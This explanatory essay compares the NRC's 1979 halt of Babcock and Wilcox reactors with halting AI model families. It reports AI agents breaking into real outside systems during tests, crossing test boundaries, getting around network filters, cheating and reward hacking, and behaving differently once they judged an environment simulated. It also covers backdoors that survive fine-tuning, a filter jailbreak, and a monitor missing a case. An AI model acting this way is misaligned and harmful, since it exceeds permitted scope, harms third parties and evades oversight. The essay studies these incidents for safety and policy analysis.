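Six months later, Rancho Seco had the opposite problem. Its integrated control system lost electrical power, and valves it controlled moved to about half open, including those that regulate auxiliary feedwater and some that release steam. The reactor tripped, and the steam generators then removed far too much heat. The reactor coolant temperature fell by about 180 °F in under half an hour, against a normal limit of 100 °F an hour that protects the reactor vessel.

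The NRC had accepted this behaviour of the feedwater valves before the 1979 restart, relying on the crew to take over by hand. In 1985 the crew tried, but could not control the flow quickly. They took about 26 minutes to restore power, which required only closing two switches in a cabinet.

This event is harder to excuse than the one at Davis-Besse because the 1980 order had required this same utility to find out what a loss of instruments and controls would do, and to prepare its operators for one. The utility had done enough for the NRC to let the plant restart that year. But when the event happened, the crew still could not quickly find two open switches, and the valves did not move to a safe position by themselves.

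The 1979 changes focused on too little feedwater, which had started the accident at Three Mile Island, so they fit some later events better than others. Four of the serious upsets before and after the accident (Rancho Seco in 1978 and 1985, Crystal River in 1980 and Davis-Besse in 1985) involved a faulty control or protection system, and two of the four severely overcooled the reactor.

### The owners' reassessment and the petition of 1987

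In January 1986 the NRC told the utilities' owners' group that the basic design requirements for these reactors needed to be re-examined because of the run of events. The group chose to do the review itself. It submitted its *Safety and Performance Improvement Program* on 15 May 1986 and revised it five times, according to the NRC's *Safety evaluation report related to Babcock and Wilcox Owners Group Plant Reassessment*. The NRC assessed the programme in that report and in a March 1988 supplement.

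The drawback of letting the owners lead was that they had a financial interest in finding that modest changes would do. But they also knew the plants best, and a joint programme could compare all the plants and apply lessons from one to the others. The B&W Owners Group's *Recommendation Tracking System Report* (1988) listed the programme's recommendations, which was useful because the trouble at Rancho Seco had come more from failing to act on advice than from a lack of it.

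The Union of Concerned Scientists did not think the programme was enough. On 10 February 1987 it petitioned the NRC to act against all utilities that operated or were building Babcock and Wilcox reactors. According to an NRC letter, the petition asked the agency to make the utilities correct the alleged safety deficiencies, to hold public hearings on whether the corrections were sufficient, and to revoke licences. The NRC catalogue describes it as a petition to suspend the operating licences and construction permits.

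Ellyn Weiss, who had fought the Oconee exception in 1979, was still the group's general counsel. In June she and the nuclear engineer Robert Pollard answered objections from the NRC staff and the owners' group. Their reply, *Supplement #4 to Petition for Immediate Action to Relieve Undue Risk* (Weiss and Pollard, 1987), began its detailed argument with the legal standard for such a petition. That summer a couple wrote to Senator Carl Levin in support of closing eight reactors. The NRC's answer to Levin named the eight, which were the seven from 1979 and Three Mile Island 1, by then running again.

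The petitioners had stronger evidence than in 1979, because the plants had made the required changes and two of them had still had serious upsets within seven months of each other. But neither upset had damaged the core, and the NRC now had years of analysis showing how much time a crew had to respond. It did not order a second shutdown of the whole class. Davis-Besse and Rancho Seco each stayed shut until the agency was satisfied with that plant, while the others kept running during the reassessment.

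That approach makes sense if the main problems are local, such as Davis-Besse's pumps or Rancho Seco's training. It makes less sense for the integrated control system, which all the plants had. But by 1986 the NRC had more evidence than in 1979 that crews could cope with such faults, and it was willing to let the utilities improve the control systems over several years.

### How much safer did the plants become?

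Serious upsets continued after the changes. From July 1979 to the end of 1985, the seven reactors accumulated about 45 reactor-years and had the three events at Crystal River, Davis-Besse and Rancho Seco, or one per 15 reactor-years. But there was no further case in which a relief valve stuck open and the crew cut back injection. At the earlier rate of one per 18 reactor-years, about 2.5 such cases would have been expected, and the chance of having none was about 8 per cent. This suggests a real improvement but does not prove one.

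The longer record is much clearer. These reactors, together with Three Mile Island 1 after its restart, have run for roughly 300 reactor-years since 1979 without core damage. At the earlier rate of one core-damage accident per 36 reactor-years, about eight more would have been expected by now, and the chance of none would be about one in 4,000. Even so, 300 reactor-years without an accident cannot rule out a true rate as high as one per 100 reactor-years.

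The shutdown alone does not explain why Babcock and Wilcox plants have had no core-damage accident since 1979. Westinghouse and Combustion Engineering plants in the United States have not had one either, and the NRC never stopped them as a class. They also changed their training, injection rules and control rooms. The most convincing evidence for the Babcock and Wilcox measures comes from individual events in which crews left injection running or closed the block valve. Those measures mainly changed what operators knew and did, and the NRC could have required them without a shutdown, though probably not as quickly or thoroughly. The new trip and pressure settings very likely prevented many openings of the relief valve, but they helped little when control power failed or all the feedwater stopped.

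Five of the seven reactors still run in 2026: the three Oconee units, Arkansas Nuclear One 1, and Davis-Besse. Their owners have replaced the steam generators with new ones of the same once-through type, so the feature that most worried the NRC in 1979 remains. Davis-Besse had another long shutdown from 2002 to 2004, after leaking boric acid ate a deep hole in the steel lid of its reactor vessel, a problem unrelated to feedwater.

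Rancho Seco restarted in 1988 and closed permanently in June 1989, when Sacramento voters decided against running it. Crystal River last produced power in 2009. Workers cut an opening in the concrete containment to replace the steam generators, and the wall cracked. The plant's owner gave up on repairs in 2013. Three Mile Island 1 closed in 2019 because it was losing money, and in 2024 its owner announced plans to restart it as the Crane Clean Energy Center.

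## Do AI models of one family share faults as these reactors did?

In 1979 the NRC reasoned from one wrecked reactor to seven undamaged ones. Its argument had four premises:

- One unit failed badly.
- Identifiable features of its design contributed to the failure.
- The other units have the same features.
- The other units do not yet have an adequate safeguard.

If all of these are true, the other units could fail in the same way, and stopping them allows time to add the safeguard. The argument isn't specific to reactors. But the NRC knew from its licensing files which plants Babcock and Wilcox had supplied, whereas "model family" can mean at least three different groups of AI models.

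### Three meanings of "model family"

A developer first trains a model on a huge amount of text, which produces its base weights. Fine-tuning then adjusts those weights, either with further examples or by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them again. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) uses the term "model lineage" for the parent and child links this creates between models.

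| Meaning of "family" | What the members share | Nearest counterpart in 1979 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same base weights | The result of one large training run, which fine-tuning then adjusts | Seven reactors with one basic design |
| Same training pipeline | Data, practice tasks and scoring rules; the weights may differ | Five plants whose pipe loads came from one faulty computer code |
| Same developer | Staff, policies, testing and monitoring | Two Three Mile Island reactors under one utility |

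Models from the same developer and models with the same base weights form overlapping but different groups. One developer can produce several sets of base weights, and another company can fine-tune a public set with its own methods.

Copies of a single model version are more alike than any two reactors. Oconee 1 and Rancho Seco had the same basic design but different pumps, wiring and crews. Copies of a model version have exactly the same weights, so if one has a fault, they all do. The fault may not show every time, because a model's output depends on the task and is partly random, but the copies fail at the same rate on the same task.

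### What shared weights pass on

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can pass from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. They told one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with an animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. In one test, the student named the owl as its favourite animal in about 60 per cent of answers, up from 12 per cent. The trait did not transfer when the teacher and student had different base models.

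A simplified calculation shows why the shared base matters. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and a small change Δ_T turns one of them into the teacher. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J × Δ_T, where J describes how the output responds to each weight. A small training step that moves the student's output towards the teacher's changes the student's weights by

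Δ_S = ε × Jᵀ × J × Δ_T

where ε is the size of the step. The overlap between the two changes is

Δ_T · Δ_S = ε × |J × Δ_T|²

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any material, even numbers, therefore tends to pull the student's weights in the direction the teacher's weights moved. If the models start from different weights, the same J no longer describes both, and the argument fails.

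*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that researchers have found subliminal learning in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in smaller open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the mechanism could be studied only in open models. If this explanation is right, a shared base model makes this kind of inheritance possible, but the fine-tuning method determines whether it happens.

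Planted faults give a cleaner test because researchers know exactly what to look for. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers planted a hidden fault that made a model disclose its confidential instructions under certain conditions, then fine-tuned the model on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The fault still worked about 40 per cent of the time. The model sorted the news with 91.55 per cent accuracy, compared with 91.68 per cent for a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so an ordinary performance test would not have revealed the fault.

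Fine-tuning can also add weaknesses. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) compares a general Llama 3.1 model with a related model fine-tuned for cybersecurity. Both used the same early internal component to recognise suspicious commands, but fine-tuning had concentrated the later processing in fewer components and tied the decision to particular wording. The researchers link these changes to new ways of evading detection. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) found that an inherited weakness can survive when models from one base are merged.

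Evidence on distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, is more limited. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) covers two open model families and mostly uses one training run per condition, so some of the differences it reports could be due to chance.

A fault in the base weights is therefore a good reason to suspect every model descended from them, but it doesn't establish that each one has the fault. Babcock and Wilcox plants still had small steam generators whatever the utility changed elsewhere in the plant. A model's inherited fault, however, can survive, weaken or disappear during fine-tuning, so someone has to test each model for it.

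### Wrong answers from different companies

Models can also share faults without sharing weights. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. For each pair of models, it measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

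On the larger leaderboard this happened 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On the smaller one it happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent at random.

Having the same developer raised agreement between models only modestly, by 6.6 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2.2 on the smaller. Sharing a basic architecture added 7.6 points on the larger one. In a third test, where 20 models rated job applicants' résumés, the effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from zero.

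Accuracy had a stronger effect on the smaller leaderboard. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the estimated increase in agreement is

5.5 + 5.4 + 2.6 = 13.5 percentage points

or about six times the effect of a shared developer. The best models from rival companies can therefore have more errors in common than two mediocre models from the same company.

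These results weaken the case for using the developer's name to define the group, but they concern exam-style questions. Choosing the same wrong answer is very different from attacking the same computer, and some of the agreement may come from badly worded questions or mistakes in the answer key. Two models can also share an architecture, which is only a layout, but have entirely separate weights.

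Models from different companies can also be very similar. Of about 3,100 questions that a Google model and one from the company Writer both got wrong, the two gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent, or all but about four. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A regulator who grouped models by developer would have put these two in different families.

### Eight models from one developer

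In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Four different models were responsible. In one incident, four runs of the same model mistook the same real company for their fictional target and attacked it. Copies with identical weights would be expected to share such a mistake.

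The company then put eight Claude models through simulations based on these and similar incidents. One scenario gave the model a task with no permitted solution. Another tested whether it would try to get past the boundary of its test environment.

| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to cross the boundary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
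| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

All eight models sometimes took severely harmful actions, which is evidence for treating the developer's models as a group. But the highest rate was almost seven times the lowest. If each model did the same amount of this work, Mythos 5 would account for 31 per cent (82/267) of the harmful runs. Stopping it alone would therefore leave more than two-thirds of them, while stopping all eight models would also stop Sonnet 5, which took such actions far less often.

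The order changes in the boundary test, where Sonnet 4.6 did worst and Mythos 5.1 made no attempts. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact rates, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

A third simulation helps to separate the effect of the base weights from that of later training. It was a simplified version of the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. None of the eight models carried out the attack, but a variant of Opus 4.8 did so in 38 per cent of runs (error range roughly 26 to 52 per cent). Anthropic had deliberately trained this variant in a way that encouraged reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring to get a high score. The variant is closely related to the ordinary Opus 4.8, so the training probably caused the difference in behaviour.

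Nobody has traced the real incidents to a cause that clearly. Anthropic found that the models repeatedly interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and persisted with tasks even when this could do harm. It found no single root cause of the biased reasoning when it searched its training data. The bias did not grow during reinforcement learning, and extra training on good conduct reduced it. The company suspects that reward hacking explains much of the difference between its models.

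The premise about identifiable features is therefore weaker here than it was in 1979. The NRC could point to the amount of water in a steam generator and explain how too little led to trouble. Anthropic had measured a tendency but had only a plausible suspicion about its origin, so it could not look up which other models had the responsible feature.

A model's good result on one fault is also weak evidence about its other faults. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined whether Claude models would continue an attempt to sabotage AI safety research. The rate was 7 per cent for Mythos Preview, 4 per cent for Sonnet 4.6, 3 per cent for Opus 4.6 and zero for Opus 4.7. Yet Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in all four of the runs described earlier.

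### Runs, rates and contradictory rankings

AISI had its own incident in July, which it described in August in its *Incident Report* (2026). It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs an agent (a model working through many steps on its own) took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions and found no resulting real-world harm.

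| Model | Developer | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models | Not listed here | 44 | 0 |

The difference between Mythos 5 and Sol is probably real, but it is less certain than the table suggests. Chance would produce a gap this large only about one time in fifty if the runs were independent, but they were not. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort.

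The clean record of the other five models is also weak evidence, because they averaged fewer than nine runs each. If a model fails at rate p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, so even nine clean runs are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in a hundred would take about 300 clean runs.

In September AISI published results for three OpenAI models in a simulation with no live targets. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The article does not give the number of runs. If Astra and Sol had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48 each, with 14 attacks by Astra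 and 3 by Sol. With 48 runs each, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

OpenAI had reported the opposite order. In its own test using hard or impossible tasks, Sol exceeded its permitted scope in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none. The company also claimed in its safety overview that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful actions in realistic browsing and office settings.

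Both sets of results could be right. OpenAI designed its test around what it had learned from the Hugging Face incident, and it may have trained Astra to avoid that kind of failure without removing a related one. The reactors had a similar problem after 1979, when changes meant to address a shortage of feedwater did less to prevent overcooling. A regulator therefore can't tell from one test result which of two related models is more dangerous.

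Capability matters as well as willingness. For a given opportunity, the chance of a harmful intrusion is roughly

P = p_attempt × p_success

where p_attempt is the chance that the model tries and p_success the chance that an attempt works. In December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time, as described in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). So even if Sol stepped out of bounds more often, Astra could do more damage when it did. That is a reason to treat generations from the same developer separately.

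### When the test is the common cause

The four Claude incidents involved models from one developer, but they also all happened in tests built by the same outside company. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

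AISI's incident had partly different causes. Its staff had deliberately given agents internet access so they could download tools. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task seem unsolvable within the permitted scope. OpenAI noted that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the open internet.

A model family is the wrong group to stop if the test environment is the main cause of the fault. Halting every Claude model would leave the faulty environment in place for the next developer's model, while fixing it would protect models from any company. The NRC likewise grouped the five plants by the faulty earthquake code they shared, not by vendor.

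The set-up explains only part of this behaviour. AISI found that agents sometimes acted this way even when they had the information to solve the task properly. Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, but revised that view after studying the transcripts. In replays of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model interacted with the real company's system about 69 per cent of the time. The rate fell to zero when researchers added a clear note that access was prohibited. Mythos 5 was harder to stop and backed off only when there was unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

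Similar behaviour has appeared at more than one developer. In July AISI found that every model in its cybersecurity tests sometimes cheated, which it defined as taking prohibited or out-of-scope action to complete the task. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives rates of 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8 per cent for Mythos Preview. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) records that two testing organisations reported further cases involving OpenAI and Anthropic models in August. The tendency may come from training methods that rival developers share, in which case a halt limited to one company would be too narrow.

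Testers had switched off the cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous requests and actions, to measure what the models could do. Anthropic later checked its classifiers against the three incidents it had studied in depth and found that they would have blocked all three. One type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. A public version with working filters may therefore be safe enough to keep running when the unfiltered test version is not. The failure at Three Mile Island, by contrast, happened during ordinary licensed operation.

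### Choosing which models to stop

A halt would naturally start with the version that failed, including every copy with the same weights that lacks a working safeguard. There is little reason to exempt any of these copies, since moving a model to another computer does not change it.

Extending the halt to all models with the same base weights makes sense when the fault is in the base, as with poisoned training data or a planted backdoor. Each model could return to service once it passed a test for that fault. If fine-tuning created the problem in one branch, the halt would include models without the fault, and if the developer used the same flawed fine-tuning on several different bases, it would miss some that have it.

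In that last case, the group to halt should be defined by the training pipeline. If investigators find that a set of practice tasks rewarded reckless behaviour, they should stop only the models trained on it. To identify those models, they need the developer's records of which model received which training, because outsiders cannot see this. Finding out how far a problem extends can also take several attempts. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of its four incidents, and the company later searched about 481 million.

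Shared faults are easier to test for in AI models than in reactors. The NRC could not cut off Rancho Seco's feedwater at full power to see whether the core would survive, but a laboratory can put every related model through the same simulated failure hundreds of times. It can measure how common the fault is instead of inferring it from a shared design, so a halt of the whole family could be short and end for each model as its results came in. However, models may behave differently when they detect a simulation. In Anthropic's simulations, its two newest models took severely harmful actions only after concluding that the environment was fake, so the measured rates could overstate or understate how often they would do so in real use.

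Halting every model from one developer is usually too broad, because the rates differed so much among Claude models and among OpenAI's. It becomes reasonable when the fault lies with the company, for example if it cannot keep test systems isolated or cannot identify which models received flawed training. The NRC made a similar distinction at Three Mile Island 1, where it questioned whether the utility was fit to run any reactor.

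## Who could order a model family halted, and what have AI pauses looked like?

The NRC could stop seven reactors because each needed a federal licence to run. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires such a licence for an AI model, so a government that wants to halt one needs another legal basis. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had an explicit power to take models off the market since August 2026. US law contains no such power, but in June the government used export controls to bring about a halt. Developers decided on the year's other main halts themselves.

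### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It puts extra duties on the providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. A provider is the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. The official wording of the power to intervene is on the European Commission's *Article 93* page. Where necessary and appropriate, the Commission may ask a provider to:

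- meet the Act's basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation
- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it

Withdrawal keeps a product from reaching new customers, while a recall also takes it back from those who already have it. As written, only the second item requires an evaluation, so the Commission could ask for a recall without one. A provider would surely object that the harshest measure needs at least as much evidence as a milder one, and an EU court might well agree. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats a recall as the most extreme response to a breach of the rules or a serious systemic risk.

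The EU can back its request with a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, as reported by Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Three per cent of annual turnover is about eleven days' worldwide sales, or about 55 days' EU sales for a company that makes a fifth of its sales there. Such a company might prefer to pay the fine once rather than stay out of the EU market for longer. By contrast, a utility that ran its reactor against an NRC order risked losing its licence.

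Before making a request, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. The NRC did much the same in May 1979 when it turned the utilities' letters into confirmatory orders. But those orders kept the reactors shut until the utilities had done the work, whereas Article 93 lets the Commission close the case once it has accepted the commitments. To keep the model off in the meantime, the Commission would have to make a suspension one of the commitments.

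By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the Commission had used Article 93. It began enforcing the rules for these models on 2 August and sent its first requests for information later that month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Some requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic in November about their safety incidents.

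If the answers are not good enough, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, under the European Commission's *Article 92*. In practice, staffing limits this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect.

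Stopping a whole family would take several requests if more than one company were involved. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model using more than a third of the computing used to train the original becomes the provider of the new version. The Commission would have to deal with that company separately, as the NRC dealt with five utilities. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet the Act's duties, so two models could share a fault from the same base weights but carry different legal obligations.

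### What US law allows

No US agency could halt a model family by suspending its licence, because federal law lets developers train and release models without permission. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a framework for vetting the most powerful new models, but it is voluntary, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted. In September, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary.

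The companies promised in the accord to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work, and to fix any problems these checks find. But the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common test, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and none of its four layers lets the government stop a model. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that in early December the accord was still voluntary and Trump was still encouraging the industry to police itself.

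California and New York have passed laws that require AI developers to disclose safety information, but neither law expressly gives a state official the power to order a model switched off. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days. The state's attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but has a 72-hour reporting deadline. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

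The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in July, comes closest of the bills in Congress to the NRC's power. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

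Its definitions leave out much of what went wrong in 2026. An incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing, and a system is covered only if its operator offers it to others. The attack on Hugging Face began inside a test of an unreleased OpenAI model, so it would probably have met neither condition. The system must also have cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A newly released model could not meet the revenue condition unless regulators counted it as part of an older product, and a model whose developer gives the weights away might never meet it.

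*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes another proposal, a Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) describes bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause all systems trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations until a federal review process is running. That pause would not depend on a shared fault, so it is closer to Lochstet's 1979 petition than to the Babcock and Wilcox orders, although its sponsors do name a condition for ending it.

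Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Trump, who has resisted limits on the AI industry, can still veto their bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong filters against dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to selected organisations, through a programme for defensive cybersecurity work. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through that programme, according to Fortune (2026).

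Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By 9:59 that evening, software that called either model got an error message pointing to the older Opus 4.8, according to AI Central's *Grounded*.

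The government therefore ordered a restriction on foreigners, which led to a worldwide halt. The order was an odd response to a weak filter, because an American could exploit the weakness as easily as a Canadian. Its legal basis was also doubtful. Lutnick relied on a power to control emerging technologies essential to national security and on a rule about foreign military intelligence, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm pointed out that in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department had not counted remote use of software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. A customer with staff in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

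The evidence for the halt was disputed. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's filters and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said this made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the technique narrow and its results routine. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tried in later tests could produce the same exploit code, including several older Claude models, two from OpenAI and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

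Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but other laboratories could check it. Just Security noted that the government published neither its order nor its reasons at the time.

The two suspended models shared base weights, so this was a halt of a model family in the narrowest of the three meanings. It did not fit the reported fault well. If officials feared that users could get past Fable 5's filters and use the abilities they blocked, they had a reason to stop Fable 5, but Mythos 5 had few such filters and its users had already been selected. The government seems to have recognised this, because on 26 June it let trusted partners use Mythos 5 again and kept Fable 5 restricted. If Anthropic's test results are right, the reported behaviour was not specific to this family, and a halt meant to prevent it would have had to include several companies' models.

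The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Researchers at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extremely strong.

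Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models and prompt warnings about serious ways around its filters. Lutnick acknowledged these pledges in a letter seen by Bloomberg (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). Florida Power knew from its order what it had to do before restart, while Anthropic had to negotiate its conditions after its models were already off. Five commissioners had to approve the first Babcock and Wilcox orders in public, but Commerce sent its letter without a review by other agencies. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026).

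The threat of such an order also affected OpenAI. In late June the company limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, but said this should not become the "long-term default", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

### Halts that the companies chose

The June halt was about what people could get a model to do. Developers imposed the later halts without an order, after incidents in which models themselves had exceeded their limits.

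After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for deployment on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and had paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, for several weeks.

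On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to different incidents, in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites over the summer. Days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted scope.

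| Halt | What stopped | Who decided | Condition for restart | Outside check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Babcock and Wilcox, 1979 | Seven reactors | Utilities agreed; the NRC made it binding | Changes listed in each order | NRC engineers before restart; a hearing afterwards on request |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Both models, for all users | Commerce restricted foreign access; Anthropic switched them off | Negotiated during the halt | A government centre tested the safeguards |
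| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some training of its latest models | OpenAI | OpenAI's own judgement | None with power over the restart |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Higher-risk training; outside cyber evaluations | Anthropic | Anthropic's own judgement | None with power over the restart |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | OpenAI | Confidence in additional safeguards | None with power over the restart |
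| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Planned public release | OpenAI | OpenAI's own judgement | None with power over the release |

These halts show that developers will sometimes stop valuable work without being ordered to. This was easier because pausing training or a future release takes nothing away from existing customers. The halts also covered more than one model. OpenAI's September pause applied to the models it considered most capable, which is a sensible boundary when nobody yet knows which of them share a fault.

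The restarts are harder to judge from outside. OpenAI resumed its largest run on 28 August, and 23 days later an agent got past the network controls. The agent questioned a chatbot, which is much less serious than attacking a company, and OpenAI reacted quickly. Still, the incident suggests that the August work had not closed every way out. In 1979 people outside the utility checked whether the work was done, and at Rancho Seco they found gaps in the operators' knowledge.

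The companies' pauses were voluntary, like the commitments the utilities made in their letters of late April 1979, before the NRC turned them into orders. No US agency could turn OpenAI's or Anthropic's pauses into orders. The European Commission could make commitments binding, but its power to restrict, withdraw or recall applies only to models on the market. The Hugging Face attack came from a model that OpenAI had not released, and GPT-6.1 Astra never reached the public, so neither model was on the market to be recalled.

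### Hosted models and released weights

Most of the leading US models run only on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control. Users send requests over the internet and never receive the weights, so one company can stop every copy at once. Anthropic took about four and a half hours to do so, while the NRC's urgent earthquake order for Surry 1 allowed 48 hours to shut down the reactor.

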